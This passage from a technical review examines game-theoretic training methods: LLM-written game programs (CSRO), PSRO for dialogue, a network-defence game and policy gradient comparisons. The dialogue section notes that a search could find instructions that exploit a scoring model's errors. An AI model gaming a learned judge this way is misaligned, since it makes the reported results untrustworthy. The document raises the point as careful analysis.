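A match lasts 1,000 throws. Random play is safe but cannot take advantage of a weak opponent, so the programs that CSRO produces try to predict the opponent instead. This pseudocode is a much simplified version of the one with the highest average score:

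```
predictors:
    REPEAT:  the opponent will repeat their last move
    HABIT:   the opponent will play their most common move
    PATTERN: the opponent will do what they usually do
             after their last two moves

give each predictor a score of 1
play the first throw at random

before each later throw:
    for each predictor:
        score = 0.985 × score
        if its last prediction was right, add 1 to score
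    for each move:
        votes = sum of score^5 over predictors expecting it
    play the move that beats the one with the most votes
```

Multiplying by 0.985 makes old results count for less. Over a long match, the score of a predictor that is right 60% of the time settles near 40, and the score of one that is right 40% of the time settles near 27. Raising the scores to the fifth power gives the better predictor about 7.6 times as many votes.

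The full program has 32 predictors. Some assume that the opponent is also predicting the program's moves. For example, if the program has usually followed paper with rock and has just played paper, one of them predicts that the opponent will play paper to beat an expected rock, which is a reason to play scissors.

### Scores against fixed opponents

Hennes and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, to write the programs. They tested the final mixtures against 43 hand-written programs from international rock-paper-scissors competitions. The table shows throws won minus throws lost per match, averaged over all 43 opponents, and the loss to the most successful opponent.

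| Method | Average score | Worst loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, linear refinement, code of five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO, linear refinement, summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| CSRO, zero-shot, summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve, summaries | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| CSRO, zero-shot, no information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
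| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) predicting every throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Chinchilla (70B) predicting every throw | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |

CSRO did far better than PSRO with reinforcement learning when CSRO had information about its opponents. But the PSRO baseline was very weak, since a random player would average about 0. Contextual regret minimisation, which learns through self-play, beat every version of CSRO in the table on both measures. The best CSRO result came from one of 14 combinations of settings, and other versions with linear refinement had differences as low as −125.8.

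The paper calls the worst loss "within-population exploitability", but this measure covers only the 43 test programs and gives little information about exploitability in the full game. The program with 32 predictors chooses most of its moves by fixed rules, so an opponent with a copy of the code could probably predict those moves and win most throws.

Each poker match lasted 100 hands. The test opponents were an almost exact equilibrium strategy computed with CFR+, a player that always calls, and a player that folds whenever possible. The table shows average winnings per match.

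| Method | Against CFR+ | Against "always call" | Against "always fold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 |
| CSRO, linear refinement | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 |
| CSRO, zero-shot | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| CFR+ | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 |

Versions that used more thorough searches lost less to CFR+, and the AlphaEvolve version won far more from the player who always calls than CFR+ did. But CFR+ plays a fixed strategy that is not adjusted to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, so a small loss to it is weak evidence of low exploitability.

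### What the method costs

Hennes and colleagues say that reinforcement learning oracles often need millions or billions of simulated games. But they do not report how many games, how much computing time or how much money either method used in these experiments, so the paper does not show that CSRO uses fewer resources.

The CSRO paper's efficiency argument instead compares CSRO with language models that choose every move. Such a model needs 1,000 calls per match. Linear refinement needs at most 11 calls per round, or 220 over 20 rounds, plus any calls for summaries. The finished programs can then play any number of matches without the model. Each call does much more work, though, because the model writes a whole program instead of predicting one throw. AlphaEvolve makes more calls than linear refinement, but the paper does not report how many.

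### Can people understand the programs?

The paper argues that people can inspect these programs in a way they cannot inspect a neural network. Its evidence is the researchers' own reading of their best programs. The researchers published two programs in full, but did not test whether other people could predict what a program would do or find its mistakes.

The poker program estimates its chance e of winning the hand, then compares the expected value of each action. Suppose the pot is P, there is no bet to match and the opponent never folds. The code values a call at eP and a raise of r at

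e(P + 2r) − r

so it prefers to raise whenever e is above one half. Hennes and colleagues write that the program raises only with very strong hands against such an opponent, but the formula requires only a better-than-even chance.

The program's comments are also unreliable. They describe a "bravery" parameter that controls the whole strategy, but the code has no such parameter. The prompt causes another error. Its rules describe forced bets of 1 and 2 chips, but its sample hands show both players putting in 1. The program follows the written rules, so it can treat a free check as a paid call and misjudge the opponent's cards.

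The rock-paper-scissors program has a bug in what the paper calls its most advanced component. This component, a predictor, assumes that the opponent uses whichever of five prediction methods is working best for the program itself. For one of the five, it looks up past moves in the wrong format, so it finds nothing and makes no prediction.

A programmer can find these faults by reading the code, which supports part of the paper's claim. But the programmer has to check hundreds of lines instead of trusting the comments, and a CSRO player may be a mixture of up to 21 programs.

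### Knowledge from the training data

The language model's training data may already have included good strategies for both games. The winning competition programs, published around 2000, kept many predictors and counter-strategies and used whichever worked best. CSRO's best program has much the same design. In poker, even the starting program came from prompting a language model for a strong strategy.

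Hennes and colleagues accept that the training data probably includes rock-paper-scissors strategies, but argue that the model still has to respond to a new mixture of opponents. The version without opponent information partly supports this argument. It scored 135.3 on average, slightly above the 130.2 of the zero-shot version with summaries, so the model could write programs that beat most of the test set without information about its opponents. But its worst loss was 614.2, compared with 66.7, which suggests that the information helped the model avoid serious weaknesses.

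This comparison cannot show whether the language model is recalling published programs or can write good ones in general. A game with newly invented rules would be a better test.

*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to optimisation problems such as packing items into bins and planning delivery routes. Language models write programs for both players. One player's programs solve problems, and the other's generate hard ones. The payoff is the percentage by which a solution exceeds a reference value, so using 11 bins when the reference is 10 gives a payoff of 10%. The solvers did better on unfamiliar problems than solvers found by the same search with a fixed problem generator. Both versions used the same method to write programs, so the benefit here seems to come from the changing opponents.

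### Choosing actions for many devices at once

A new oracle can also help when each decision has too many options for ordinary reinforcement learning. In *CyGym* (2025), Lanier and Vorobeychik simulate a computer network in which an attacker tries to take over devices while a defender scans, cleans or upgrades them. A player can act on any set of devices at once, so with 20 devices there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets for each type of action.

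Their oracle still learns a critic, a neural network that estimates the long-term payoff of an action. It uses the critic to build each action in four steps:

1. For each device, score every action that affects only that device, as well as doing nothing.
2. Keep the five options with the highest scores.
3. Choose one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/0.5).
4. Merge the choices for all the devices into one action.

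If two options score 2 and 1, the search picks the better one 88% of the time. The number of options to score grows only in proportion to the number of devices, but the search can miss actions that work well only in combination. Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge this weakness and argue that PSRO can still make progress with a reply that is better than the current policy but not the best. The merged action also has only one type, so if the search picks cleaning for one device and upgrading for another, both get the same treatment.

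In a scenario based on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign, the trained attacker earned 1,328 against the trained defender. A random attacker earned 1,085, and one that did nothing still earned 971 because many devices were already compromised at the start. Against the trained attacker, the trained defender's payoff was −14.7, compared with −38.4 for no defence and −442.2 for a fixed schedule of scans and resets.

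Lanier and Vorobeychik take these results to confirm an approximate equilibrium, but the results rule out only a few simple alternatives. They compare the search with ordinary reinforcement learning only on an artificial two-dimensional problem, which does not show how much the new oracle helped in the network game.

### A simpler solver from an automated search

The meta-strategy solver that AlphaEvolve produced for Li and colleagues was complicated, and they reduced it by hand to a short one called Projection Matching. It repeats these steps for each player:

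1. Calculate what each policy in the population earns against the opponents' current mixture.
2. Subtract the plain average of these payoffs and add the results to running totals.
3. Play policies in proportion to their positive totals.

Suppose three policies earn 3, 1 and −1. Subtracting their average of 1 makes the totals 2, 0 and −2, so the player uses only the first policy. If they next earn 0, 3 and 0, the totals become 1, 2 and −3, and the probabilities become one third, two thirds and zero. The solver runs for 1,000 steps, plus 20 for each policy after the first, and returns the average mixture.

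On the 14 games that AlphaEvolve had not used, Projection Matching typically left exploitability about 13% lower than the complicated solver did. The original design used separate solvers for training and for the final mixture, but using the training solver for both worked slightly better. The comparison is not fully independent, because Li and colleagues also looked at results on these 14 games when deciding what to remove. They ran the search only once, so another run might produce a different design.

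### PSRO for dialogue

*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) applied PSRO to the behaviour of language models. In one game, two models exchange messages to trade fruit, and each has private values for each type of fruit. A policy is an instruction about tone. Another language model reads the conversation and calculates the payoffs. To find a best response, the oracle prompts a language model to suggest new tones, tests each against the current equilibrium and returns the one that has the highest payoff.

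The run began with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and "submissive" was the most probable at equilibrium. PSRO then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". The final equilibrium mostly used "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic". The Nash bargaining solution favoured "calm", which suggests that both sides might gain more by staying calm.

Gemp and colleagues did not measure how exploitable the PSRO result was; their exploitability figures come from CFR with a fixed list of instructions. In 200 fruit-trading games, switching from the uninstructed model to the CFR strategy gained 0.038 on average, while the summed gain from deviating from that strategy was 0.009. The payoffs are also uncertain. In tests on fruit trades with known values, the scoring model's average error was 6% of the payoff range, and in one published example its output included a trade the players had not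 agreed to. An oracle that searches for high scores could therefore find instructions that exploit the scoring model's mistakes instead of improving the negotiation.

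## A 7,000-run comparison with ordinary policy gradient methods

PSRO trains and stores many policies, so it is worth using only if it produces better results than a simpler method could with the same training. In 2025, Rudolph and colleagues compared it with ordinary self-play on five large games. They hypothesized that well-tuned policy gradient methods match or beat deep learning methods built on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information.

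A policy gradient method changes a network's action probabilities directly, making an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected and less likely if it led to a worse one. A common example, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, also limits how much each update can change the policy. Papers on games with hidden information had mostly used PPO as a weak baseline, because self-play can cycle forever in games like rock-paper-scissors.

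### Magnetic mirror descent

The hypothesis came from the success of magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a self-play method from *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...* by Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022). At each step, a player replaces their current policy π_old with the policy π that maximises

Σₐ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

Here q(a) is what action a would earn against the opponent's current policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two policies. Each term has its own job:

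- Σₐ π(a) q(a) favours actions that earn more.
- α KL(π, ρ) pulls the policy towards a "magnet" ρ, usually the policy that plays every action with equal probability.
- (1/η) KL(π, π_old) keeps the new policy close to the old one, so η sets the size of the step.

For a finite list of actions, the solution is a formula. The new probability of action a is proportional to

[ π_old(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × exp(η q(a)) ]^(1/(1+αη))

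With α = 0, the magnet has no effect and the formula becomes multiplicative weights. In rock-paper-scissors, the players' average strategies then approach equilibrium, but their current strategies do not. If both players start near the uniform mixture and take steps of η = 0.1, each reacts to the opponent's previous strategy, so they circle the equilibrium and move about 0.17% further from it with every step. With α = 0.2, the magnet's pull outweighs this drift. The players move about 1.8% closer to equilibrium with every step, which reduces their distance from it by 84% after 100 steps.

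In rock-paper-scissors the magnet happens to be the equilibrium, but in other games it biases the result. In the game with a joker that wins 0.4 against rock, paper and scissors, the equilibrium is always to play the joker. With α = 0.2, MMD settles on playing it only 71% of the time, and summed exploitability is 0.23. With α = 0.1, MMD plays the joker 95% of the time, and summed exploitability falls to 0.04.

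Sokota and colleagues proved that on a payoff table MMD approaches this compromise exponentially fast if η is at most α/L², where L is the size of the largest payoff. A smaller α therefore gives a more accurate answer but requires smaller steps. To get closer to a true equilibrium, one can reduce α and η during training, as the Stratego program Ataraxos does, or let the magnet follow the policy. Both versions did about as well as CFR in small games when they updated each information state separately, although the proof does not cover that case.

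With neural networks, MMD was less exploitable than PPO and neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) in two larger board games, but Sokota and colleagues had tuned MMD and left the other methods at their default settings. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that PPO has much the same components as MMD. PPO maximises reward, limits the size of each update and can add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. With a uniform magnet, MMD's second term is the same entropy bonus, apart from a constant.

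The researchers suspected that earlier studies had set PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, too low. Seven widely used software libraries give it a default weight between 0 and 0.01, which suits single-agent problems, where randomness mainly helps with exploration. In the new experiments, weights between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results.

### Five games with exact exploitability

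Rudolph and colleagues argue that the usual tests could not have answered the question. Most papers measure exact exploitability only in tiny games such as Leduc poker. There, a learner visits the same few information states repeatedly, and success depends on getting the probabilities in each almost exactly right. In a large game, a player must act sensibly in a vast number of situations that never came up in training.

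For large games, researchers usually report the results of matches between programs instead. These results can form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Different papers also use different opponents, so nobody can compare their scores.

The team therefore wrote software that computes exact best responses in five larger games. The biggest game in their list of earlier exact measurements had 24,576 information states.

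| Game | Information states | First player's average payoff at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| 3x3 Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| 3x3 Dark Hex, abrupt | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

In the four board games, players cannot see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell must choose another, except in the abrupt versions, where the player loses the turn. The software uses a description of the game about 1,000 times more compact than its tree, and takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds to evaluate a pair of policies. The standard routine in OpenSpiel ran out of memory on all five games. Other researchers have started to use the new software. For example, *NashDreamer* (2026) uses it for phantom tic-tac-toe.

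### How the runs were organised

The comparison covered seven algorithms. Three were generic policy gradient methods: PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO. The others were NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER (a neural version of CFR) and R-NaD, the regularised self-play algorithm behind DeepNash.

For each algorithm, the team drew 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They did this by scaling the default values, mostly by factors between one eighth and eight. They ran each combination three times on each game, for 10 million steps, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best combinations for each algorithm and game ten times each, which added 1,750 runs. These reruns used new random seeds because the best score among 50 combinations may be partly due to luck.

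In total, the 7,000 runs covered 350 combinations and took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

### Results by game

PPO, MMD and PPG did best, and about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD came close to or matched them in a few cases, but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO did badly in abrupt Dark Hex and both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe.

The next table gives PSRO's exploitability in the board games, measured as the average of the two players' gains, so the worst possible score is 1. The last column comes from an extra experiment in which each reply trained for 20 times as many games.

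| Game | Score reached by the best tenth of settings | Median | Best tenth, longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x3 Dark Hex | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 3x3 Dark Hex, abrupt | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

In a game without draws, an exploitability score of 0.75 means that the best possible opponent would win seven games out of eight. MMD was far harder to exploit. The team tested their version of it against an opponent trained by reinforcement learning and measured exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. A trained opponent gives only a lower bound, but the gap to PSRO is large.

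In ordinary 3x3 Dark Hex, several PSRO settings found an exact equilibrium with some random seeds and not with others. The game is unusual in that the first player can win every time without randomising, which may explain this result. The team published a strategy that does so. Once PSRO finds and plays such a policy, the second player loses whatever they do, so exploitability is zero. PSRO then doesn't have to work out a mixture, which is why it needs so many policies in other games.

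For the head-to-head matches, the team chose policies with typical exploitability from the second set of runs, along with a nearly exact equilibrium computed by a variant of CFR. The generic policy gradient methods beat or tied all the other learned policies and performed about equally against each other. PSRO and ESCHER did worst. The team argues that matches alone would be weak evidence, but here they agree with the exact exploitability measurements.

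### The version of PSRO in the comparison

Rudolph and colleagues ran OpenSpiel's implementation of the original PSRO. It used a deep Q-network (DQN) to find replies, which estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They did not test later versions such as Pipeline PSRO, XDO, Anytime PSRO or Self-Play PSRO, and they acknowledge that one of the dozens of variants might do better.

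Each reply trained for 1,000 games by default and for between 125 and 8,000 in the tuning runs. In the Efficient PSRO experiments, each reply trained for 10,000 games, even though the poker variants were thousands of times smaller. Many of the replies in the new comparison were therefore probably weak.

Training each reply for longer did not help, as the last column of the table shows, because the total was fixed at 10 million steps. At about ten moves a game, a reply that trains for 160,000 games uses 1.6 million steps, which leaves room for only six replies in the whole run. PSRO needs a fair number of good replies, and 10 million steps may be too few to train them. In 13-card Goofspiel, Zhang and colleagues found that PSRO with a Nash solver was still improving after 150 million steps. Preliminary experiments for the comparison suggested that all seven algorithms would keep improving beyond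 10 million steps, so the results show which algorithms learn fastest, but not how well each would eventually play.

The default values may also have favoured the policy gradient methods. Their entropy bonus started at 0.05, a value taken from the MMD paper, which had used two of the same five games. PSRO's defaults came mostly from OpenSpiel's example scripts. The team tuned eight of PSRO's settings but not its meta-strategy solver. PSRO's lowest possible learning rate was 0.00125, five times PPO's default. This cannot fully explain PSRO's weaker results, since NFSP had the same default learning rate as PSRO and did better.

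Another of the team's results suggests that poorly trained best responses are not the only problem. They ran fictitious play with exact best responses for 512 rounds. In abrupt Dark Hex and the two tic-tac-toe games, it was still between about 190 and 800 times as exploitable as discounted CFR, a faster variant of CFR, after the same number of rounds. Double oracle chooses its targets differently, so these figures do not carry over to PSRO, but a best-response method can be very slow in these games even with a perfect oracle.

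### Later comparisons

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave PSRO a stronger oracle in *NashPG*, training its replies with PPO for 25 rounds of 10,000 network updates each. MMD received 250,000 updates in total. PSRO and NFSP still often converged more slowly than NashPG, the paper's own method, and in some games they never caught up with the regularised methods.

NashPG is a policy gradient method that trains for a while with a fixed magnet, then makes the current policy the new magnet and repeats. In the joker game with α = 0.2, letting the policy settle before each change of magnet would raise the probability of the joker from 71% to 95% and then to 99%, so the bias disappears without weakening the pull. R-NaD works similarly but changes the rewards and uses a less common update rule. When Yu and colleagues replaced that rule with PPO, R-NaD improved greatly in the larger games.

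The table shows NashPG's average winnings per game against each of the other methods in three games too large for exact measurement. In liar's dice and Battleship, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The poker figures are in scaled chips.

| Opponent | Liar's dice, five dice each | Battleship | No-limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.111 |
| PSRO | 0.153 | 0.092 | 0.149 |
| NFSP | 0.119 | 0.174 | 0.163 |
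| R-NaD | 0.163 | 0.107 | 0.104 |

NashPG won about 55% of its Battleship games against PSRO, a margin of 0.092, and about 58% of its liar's dice games, a margin of 0.153. PSRO was no longer far behind the other methods, and in these two games it did slightly better against NashPG than R-NaD did. The comparison has its own weaknesses, because the researchers were testing a method they had designed, they also used the original form of PSRO, and methods that play close matches can still differ greatly in exploitability.

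Policy gradient methods have since improved on the 2025 results. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) trained several such methods for about 4 million games each on liar's dice and the two abrupt board games. Their tuned baselines were less exploitable than those of Rudolph and colleagues, whose team had included Farina. Their new algorithm, VRPO, lowered exploitability by at least another 15%.

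PPO judges an action partly by what happens later, including moves that the players choose at random. In most single-agent problems this randomness fades as the policy improves, but in these games an equilibrium player has to keep randomising, so the noise persists. VRPO removes this noise by averaging over the possible later moves instead of using only the sampled ones. Fan and Farina did not test PSRO, but a new version of it would now have to beat stronger competing methods than in 2025.

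Recent work on PSRO has mostly addressed other questions. Zhang and colleagues compared Global PSRO only with other versions of PSRO and used none of these five games. Wang and colleagues tested Virtual Double Oracle on small games, without a policy gradient baseline. Li and colleagues evaluated their automatically designed solver with exact best responses, which leaves out the training needed to learn each response.

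### Games and uses outside the comparison

Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established their hypothesis. They tested five games, four of which are very similar, and do not expect the algorithms to rank the same way in every game.

All five games are also short. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) points out that such benchmarks contain little or no difficult exploration, where a learner has to make many good moves before it receives any reward. The paper offers longer games in which exploitability is still quick to compute. To help with exploration, it changes where training games start and keeps a regularised policy gradient method as the learner.

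The comparison does not cover general-sum games such as negotiation, where low exploitability does not guarantee a good agreement or success with an unfamiliar partner. It also does not cover double oracle with a fast exact oracle, such as the robot's route planner.

Some users also want the population itself. An economist studying an auction may need the table of payoffs between strategies, and AlphaStar's exploiters were useful because they exposed particular weaknesses. A single self-play policy provides neither a payoff table nor exploiters, even if it is harder to beat.

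### PSRO and CFR in one framework

In *A Unified Perspective on Deep Equilibrium Finding*, Wang, Černý and colleagues (2022) saw conflicting evidence on whether PSRO or CFR was better. They thought the answer probably depended on the game, so they built UDEF, a system that can behave like either method or learn something in between.

Both methods repeatedly compute a response and combine it with earlier ones. PSRO combines action probabilities, while CFR adds up regrets and only then turns them into probabilities. UDEF does this in four steps:

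1. Neural networks estimate the value of each action, the probability of reaching the situation and the average value of the current policy there.
2. Another network, the pre-transform, turns these estimates into a list of 16 numbers.
3. The system averages the list with those from earlier rounds.
4. A final network, the post-transform, turns the average into action probabilities.

Suppose two actions have values of 2 and 1, and the current policy plays them equally often. If the pre-transform converts values into probabilities, the actions get 73% and 27%. The post-transform leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the system works like PSRO. If the pre-transform computes regrets instead, they are proportional to 0.5 and −0.5. The post-transform then sets probabilities in proportion to positive regret, as CFR does, so the new policy always plays the first action. Because both transforms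 are neural networks, training can adjust them gradually from one method towards the other.

The system trains the networks by finding each player's best response to the current policies, then having the networks imitate a mixture of 95% current policy and 5% best response. The paper offers a proof that this always lowers summed exploitability, but the proof assumes that the opponent's policy stays fixed while each player's policy changes. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players choose rock 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each, the sum is 0.02. Moving both players 5% of the way toward always playing paper, the best response, raises it to 0.081.

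The experiments used only Leduc poker, with three random seeds per setting. When UDEF started from NFSP and trained only the two transforms, it reached lower exploitability than NFSP in most settings. Starting from a neural version of CFR, it also improved in some settings, but needed a learning rate ten times lower to stay stable. Training the averaging step as well made learning less stable, and the CFR version then beat its baseline with only one of the three sampling settings.

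Those settings determine how much the system learns from games played by new responses versus old ones. The paper defines the scale in two opposite ways, so its results do not show which kind of game is more useful. Wang and colleagues also used NFSP to represent the PSRO family and did not test UDEF against PSRO with a Nash solver.
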